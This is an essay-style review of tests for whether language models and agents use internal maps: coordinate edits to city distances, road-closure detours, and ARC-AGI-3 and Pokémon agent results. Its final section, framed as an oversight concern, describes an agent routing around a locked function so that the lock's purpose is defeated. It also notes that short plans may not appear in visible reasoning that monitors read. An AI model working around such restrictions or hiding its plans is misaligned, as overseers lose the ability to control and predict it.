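*GeoFidelity-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-generated street views, gives Cape Town's latitude and longitude as −33.92 and 18.42 degrees, and Bogotá's as 4.71 and −74.07. The shortest distance between two points on the Earth's surface, treated as a sphere, is

*d* = 2*r* arcsin √[sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2)],

where *r* is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km, φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. Here Δφ is 38.63 degrees and Δλ is 92.49 degrees. The sum under the root is 0.109 + 0.827 × 0.522 = 0.541, which gives a distance of about 10,530 km.

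If a researcher moves Cape Town 20 degrees west, Δλ falls to 72.49 degrees, the sum under the root to 0.398, and the distance to about 8,710 km. The same move takes Cape Town further from Bangkok, at 13.76 and 100.50 degrees, so that distance should grow from about 10,150 to 11,960 km. An edit that only made every number larger could not produce both changes. Cape Town's new position is in the open Atlantic, so there is no other country the model could mistake it for.

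The table compares what three hypotheses predict. The first six rows assume that the edit changes only the city's coordinates and that the model does not write out its reasoning.

| Question | Memorised pair facts | Links combined on demand | Coordinates used in a calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town to Bogotá, unedited | 10,530 km if the pair is memorised | Roughly 10,530 km | 10,530 km |
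| The same, after a shift of 10 degrees | No change | No change | 9,610 km |
| The same, after a shift of 20 degrees | No change | No change | 8,710 km |
| Cape Town to Bangkok, after a shift of 20 degrees | No change from 10,150 km | No change from 10,150 km | 11,960 km |
| Bearing from Cape Town to Bogotá, after a shift of 20 degrees | Stays at 273 degrees | Stays at 273 degrees | 284 degrees |
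| Which is nearer to Cape Town after a shift of 20 degrees | Bangkok | Bangkok | Bogotá |
| Unedited pairs whose distance no text states | Poor | Worse when more links are needed | About as good as other pairs |
| Benefit of written reasoning, unedited | Small | Grows with the number of links | Depends on how hard the arithmetic is |

Under the middle hypothesis, a model might know the distances and directions from London to Cape Town and to Bogotá, and combine them to work out how far Cape Town is from Bogotá. In Qin and colleagues' mosaic experiments, models mostly combined relations this way when asked, although some answers about family trees suggested that they used stored locations instead.

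Written reasoning could make the third hypothesis harder to test. A model may remember "33.9° S, 18.4° E" as text and put it into the formula, which would give the right distance without any map-like arrangement of cities. But few models are likely to apply the formula accurately without writing out the steps. If the edit changes the distance only with reasoning on, the model can calculate with stored coordinates, but probably does so in its written reasoning. If the edit also changes the distance with reasoning off, there is stronger evidence that the model calculates it internally.

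Results on a simpler problem give some support to the last two rows of the table. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to compare familiar things, such as the populations of two countries, and to compare the heights of strangers using statements in the prompt. Accuracy was higher for familiar things that were further apart in rank, and lower for strangers when the model had to combine more statements. Of the 18 models, 15 showed both patterns, as did the average results of 40 people who learned an order and were then tested on it and on new items.

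The models also needed more written reasoning for longer chains of statements. By analogy, a model that compares distances using coordinates should make most of its mistakes when the distances are nearly equal. Before the edit, Bangkok is only about 380 km nearer to Cape Town than Bogotá is, so comparing the two distances should be hard. But rough word associations could produce the same pattern, since they make a very large country easy to tell from a very small one. The edit is therefore still needed, because accuracy alone can't show whether the model uses coordinates.

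### Controls, and how the test could mislead

The simplest control is an edit of the same size in a random direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of which language a model writes in, describes scaling random vectors to match the length of the real edit. But hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the model uses, and it may have no effect for that reason alone. A stricter control would be an equally large edit along the direction for a city's population or elevation. If that edit also reduced the model's estimate of the distance to Bogotá, the original effect would not be specific to location.

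Researchers should also check that the edit doesn't change other knowledge. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a method whose edits succeeded 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B but made 21% of correct answers about unrelated items wrong. In the proposed test, the edited model should still correctly give Cape Town's population and the distance from Cairo to Dubai.

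The most likely false positive is that the edit changes which country the model places the city in. An edit towards the west might make the model treat Cape Town as Brazilian and give a distance from Brazil to Bogotá, which would also be shorter than 10,530 km. Asking for the city's country and language would catch obvious cases, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that some change in them may be unavoidable. A better check is to ask for the distances to about 20 cities and find the single position that fits them best. That position should be in the Atlantic and move steadily as the edit grows if the model uses the edited coordinates, but it should jump to Brazil if the edit has changed the country.

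Researchers could help rule out memorised distances by training a model on the coordinates of invented towns without ever stating the distances between them. These towns would also have no familiar vocabulary around them. But Park's results show that a model can fail to add new places to a good map, so a failure with invented towns would not show that the model ignores the coordinates of real ones.

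A negative result with real cities would also be ambiguous. The model may undo an edit to a single layer or token, which is why Heinzerling and Inui edited five layers and up to four tokens at once. Or the model may not use the direction that the probe found. The calibration step helps resolve this ambiguity. If the edited model gives Cape Town's longitude as −2 degrees but still puts the city 10,530 km from Bogotá, the edit has clearly reached the model's knowledge of longitude, and the distance must come from something else.

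### Why routes need blocked roads

The straight-line distance between two places depends only on their positions, but a route also depends on the roads. This is why Xia and colleagues' model could learn where 200 invented places were and still produce no correct routes between them. It is also unclear how moving a city should change a route, because if Cape Town were moved into the Atlantic, the roads around it would not move too.

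Ordinary route questions are also a poor test, because the models trained on the shortest taxi routes answered them well but often failed after a detour. Blocking a road forces a model to use its knowledge of other roads.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) comes closest to a causal test of route knowledge. The researchers trained the GPT-2 XL architecture on random walks through Manhattan and found an internal pattern for each intersection. They inserted one intersection's pattern, gave the model a legal move, and checked which intersection's pattern strengthened most. They describe the resulting map as highly faithful, unlike the distorted map that Vafa and colleagues drew from a similar model's routes. Intersections with the same legal moves had similar patterns, and distance on the map mattered less. The map looks more like a graph with labelled links than a metric map. The test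 covered only single moves, so it does not show whether the model could plan a way around a closed street.

A test could combine closing a road with changing where the model represents a town. Suppose a straight road runs 100 km from a start at (0, 0) to a goal at (100, 0). Straight roads also connect both ends to town A at (50, 30) and town B at (50, −40). The model learns the positions of all four places and which roads exist, but not the roads' lengths. When the direct road closes, the detour through A is 2 × √(50² + 30²), or about 117 km, and the detour through B is about 128 km. The researcher then shifts the model's representation of B 30 km north, to (50, −10). With B at that position, the detour through it would be about 102 km.

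A model with only route memory would keep recommending the closed road. A model with a plain relational graph could find a detour, but the edit should not change which one it picks, since both detours have two links. Only a model that computes road lengths from the coordinates should switch from A to B. While the direct road is open, moving B should make no difference, because the direct road is still the shortest route after the edit.

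## Agents: exploring unfamiliar environments and writing maps down

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. It usually has to discover the layout of its surroundings, unlike the models in most of the earlier experiments, and it can write down what it finds. In 2026 agents became very good at unfamiliar games. Much of the improvement came from letting them keep their notes and reasoning, so it is unclear how much they need an internal map.

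### What a map would do for a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent has to correct the totals on an online shop's invoices. The code spans thousands of files, and the agent can learn what is in a file only by opening it. It finds that the invoice program calls a price calculator, which calls a discount function. In another file, it sees that the checkout page calls the same price calculator. If it can combine these links, it knows before editing anything that changing the discount function could also change what customers pay at checkout, even though no single file shows this.

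The same knowledge helps if something goes wrong. When a test fails after several edits, the agent has to work out which earlier version to return to. If another team has locked the discount function, the agent needs a workaround, perhaps correcting the total after the price calculator has run. It can roughly estimate how much work is left from the number of links between the fault and the invoice. If its next task is a bug at checkout, it can start from what it already knows.

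With only route memory, the agent could repeat the commands that fixed the last bug but do little else. A relational graph is enough for everything in this example, since code has no compass directions. But the agent may not have to hold the graph internally, because it can search the files for every call to a function, restore an old version with version-control software, and keep a list of links in a notes file.

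### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well agents learn in new surroundings. The benchmark has 135 handmade, turn-based games, each with several levels. At each step, an agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells the agent the rules, the goal or which cells belong to the same object.

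The score depends on how many actions the agent takes on each level, compared with the median for people who completed that level the first time they played the game. An agent gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than that median. This is harder than matching a typical person, partly because the median leaves out people who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

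The best model scored 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one action rotated a bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped the bucket in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.

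The models also failed to apply what they had learned to the next level, sometimes because they had learned the wrong thing. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions with the incorrect hypothesis that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking the targets. As in the sunburst maze, the model had succeeded without using the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

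### What the test setups supply

The software around a model, called a harness, determines what information the model keeps between moves. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

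OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and received a summary of old material that would otherwise have been deleted. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. Some of the earlier models' failures to learn from one level to the next may therefore have come from the harness, though OpenAI gives no matching comparison for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly.

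ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model chooses which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table combines scores from OpenAI, Zeng and colleagues, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two rows for Sol cover the public games.

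| Model | Standard setup | With more support | What the extra support was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Kept reasoning and summaries |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 95.4% | Schema, which has the model write the rules as a program |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Provider adapter |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Provider adapter |

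The gap suggests that these models can work out how a game operates but lose much of that understanding when they have to rebuild it from short notes at every move. Their weights don't change while they play, so most of what they need to keep is in their context, as reasoning and a record of the game.

Preserving the model's hidden reasoning probably doesn't fully explain why the adapter helped. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. With effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% with the adapter. There should have been little or no hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the adapter may have helped by preserving more of the game's history. On the standard setup, Astra scored only 17.5% with "low" effort. It might have put its conclusions in hidden reasoning that the harness discarded,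 whereas with effort set to "none" it had to write them in visible text. ARC Prize doesn't explain either result.

Better memory cannot explain all the progress since March, because scores also rose on the standard setup. On games that ARC Prize does not publish, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and then GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 81.2%, according to Faisal, though an earlier report gave 79%.

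With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra also explored efficiently, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. An agent that tried actions at random until something worked could not do this, so Astra must form a good working model of each game early on. However, the score counts only actions taken in the game, and Astra can try out many moves in its reasoning first. Its efficiency is therefore better evidence of planning than of a map inside the network.

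The games are also simpler than most places where an agent would work, because they have fixed goals and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A shop's code, by contrast, can change while the agent is reading it.

### Finding the way in Pokémon

Playing Pokémon FireRed is closer to ordinary navigation. The player travels between towns through caves, forests and buildings, and often has to return to an earlier place with something found later. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the game with a harness that supplied only images. Anthropic has reported the same for Claude Fable 5, according to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Both models had to work out where they were from screenshots, without coordinates from the game's memory.

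Finishing FireRed shows that a model can navigate a large world for a long time, but not that it learned the layout by exploring. The game came out in 2004, and players have published detailed guides to every area, so a model may know the route from its training text. This could be one reason Sol finished FireRed but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Finishing the game also doesn't measure how many wrong turns the model took or how many rooms it searched twice.

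OpenAI also cites a demonstration in which Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data ended. That rules out a memorised solution, but the game involves little navigation. A better test would rearrange the towns and caves of FireRed and compare how many steps the model takes in the original and altered worlds.

### Maps in words, programs and drawings

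Some agents write something very like a map. One of GPT-6 Astra's notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives its position, what it is carrying and the direction it faces. Animals that navigate by path integration must also track position and direction. Other notes list the coordinates of each control or the order in which to move several parts of a mechanism. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 also turned some of the games into algebraic notation.

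In a separate test where Astra could run its own code, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added others for combat and moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game, which would expose a wrong theory like the one Opus 4.7 carried into its second level.

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, requires this procedure. The model has to decide what the objects are and write the rules as a program. Schema tests the program against the record of past moves, and the model then uses the program to plan. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games. The scores slightly overstate performance on a single attempt, because the team reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

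Smaller models can also benefit from written records. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tested its ideas in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. Recording rejected hypotheses is useful because an agent might otherwise test them again after its context is cleared.

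Researchers tried training models to write maps before agents did it on their own. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a model read a description of a grid with obstacles and had to write the only valid path from start to goal. The researchers trained it on 50,000 grids of up to 10 by 10 cells, then tested it on grids of up to 20 by 20.

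Before giving the path, the model wrote what Kim and colleagues call a cognitive map. Starting at (0, 0), it wrote that going up leads to (0, 1) and going right to (1, 0), while down and left are dead ends. It did the same for each new cell until it reached the goal, then traced its steps back to find the path. The training grids had difficulties of up to 15 on the researchers' scale. Models that wrote maps solved more than 40% of the grids at difficulty 25, whereas the accuracy of models trained without maps fell sharply beyond the training range.

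One of the models trained without maps wrote the path backwards from the goal before writing it forwards. Reversing the path was enough to solve path-star graphs, where only one link leads into each node. In a grid, several cells can lead to the goal, so the model has to find the path before it can write it in reverse. The map helped because it listed the alternatives.

Kim and colleagues found that prompting alone did not make their models write useful maps. More recent models evidently don't need special training to do this, since Astra wrote its notes and programs without being told to use that form.

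Drawing a rough map can also help models that work from images. VSI-Bench, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, asks questions about videos of rooms. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy at judging which object was closest to another rose from 46% to 56% when it first placed the objects on a 10-by-10 grid. In MindCube, a 2025 benchmark by Yin and colleagues, a model sees a few photographs of a scene and answers questions about parts that are out of view. Training a small model to draw a map and then reason from it raised accuracy from 37.8% to 60.8%, and further training with rewards raised it to 70.7%. The model that scored 37.8% had not been trained on such questions, so practice probably accounts for part of the gain.

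### When building the map is also searching it

Written reasoning makes it hard to tell whether a model has a map or is looking for a route. If it writes "from Mill the road leads to Quay", it is both recording a link and taking a step in its search. Kim and colleagues' models stopped adding to their maps when they reached the goal, so they wrote a complete record of a search for one destination. If the path is wrong, the model may have recorded a false link or followed correct links badly.

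Researchers could separate writing the map from planning with it by asking a model to write down every link before they reveal the goal, then changing one entry in the list and asking for a route. A model that uses the list should give the route that the altered entry implies. If it gives the original route instead, it must be relying on the description of the place or on its hidden states. This is the same kind of test as moving Quay inside a model, but it needs no access to the model's internals.

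A model that follows the altered list might still have an internal map. Its hidden states could arrange the places in a grid as it reads the list, as they did in the random-walk experiments, so the model may use the written map to build an internal one.

### Do agents need better internal maps?

Some evidence suggests that agents can manage with notes, search and tools. Schema raised Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing Sol's weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar point about Astra's 99.9%. The winning entry in this year's ARC Prize paper competition, by Fox and colleagues, gives a model a complete record of its observations and actions, which it can search with code. The agent can then look up how it reached a place instead of remembering.

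Mondal and colleagues had earlier divided planning among several copies of GPT-4. They tested this system on CogEval's graphs and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. With three disks, the system solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 alone and made no illegal moves. Searching two moves ahead gave the best balance between performance and computation.

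Better internal maps may still be needed because these aids leave some of the work to the model. A search program can only explore the rules it is given, and in ARC-AGI-3 the model has to guess those rules from coloured cells. Opus 4.7 had seen both the rotation and the paint, so a longer record of its moves might not have helped it connect them. The more than tenfold rise in scores on the standard setup also suggests that improving the model itself helps. Writing out a search takes time, which an agent may not have when its surroundings are changing.

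The results so far suggest that notes and tools help an agent store and search a long history, and that a better model helps it work out what the history means. Interpreting the history need not involve anything like a map. Astra may just be better at reasoning about rules, and none of the published ARC-AGI-3 results includes a measurement of its hidden states. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, is impressed that Astra builds explicit symbolic models of the games, but stresses that nobody knows how robust this ability is and that little is public about how the system works.

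A more decisive experiment would give strong and weak open models the same notes and tools. If these aids make internal maps unnecessary, models whose hidden states contain a clear map of the environment should do no better than models of similar general ability without one, and erasing the map should make no difference as long as the notes remain. If internal maps matter, erasing them should cause specific mistakes, such as returning to the wrong room, even with correct notes in the prompt. Changing the notes while leaving the internal map intact would test whether the model relies on the notes instead.

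### Predicting and overseeing agents

An agent that can find a detour is more capable but also harder to restrict. The team that locked the discount function may have wanted to stop anyone changing prices. If so, an agent that corrects the total at a later step completes its task but defeats the purpose of the lock. To predict this, the team needs to know which other ways of changing the total the agent has found, as well as which files it is allowed to edit.

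If the agent computed the detour from an internal map, the plan might not appear in its written reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 could plan a few links ahead without writing anything out, and the way around a locked function could easily be that short. Longer plans are more likely to appear in the written reasoning, at least in models with similar limits, so a short, harmless-looking explanation is weak evidence that an agent has not planned several steps ahead.

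A written map is easier to check. The team could compare the agent's list of links with the code, correct a mistake, and see which routes to the invoice total the agent knows about. But not everyone who wants to inspect a written map may be able to, since the setup that produced Astra's best scores preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not see. Some of Astra's visible notes are also in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which a reader can follow only by replaying the game. Even a readable map helps people predict what the agent will do only if the agent uses it. The team could test this in a copy of the code by changing one link in the notes and watching which file the agent opens next.
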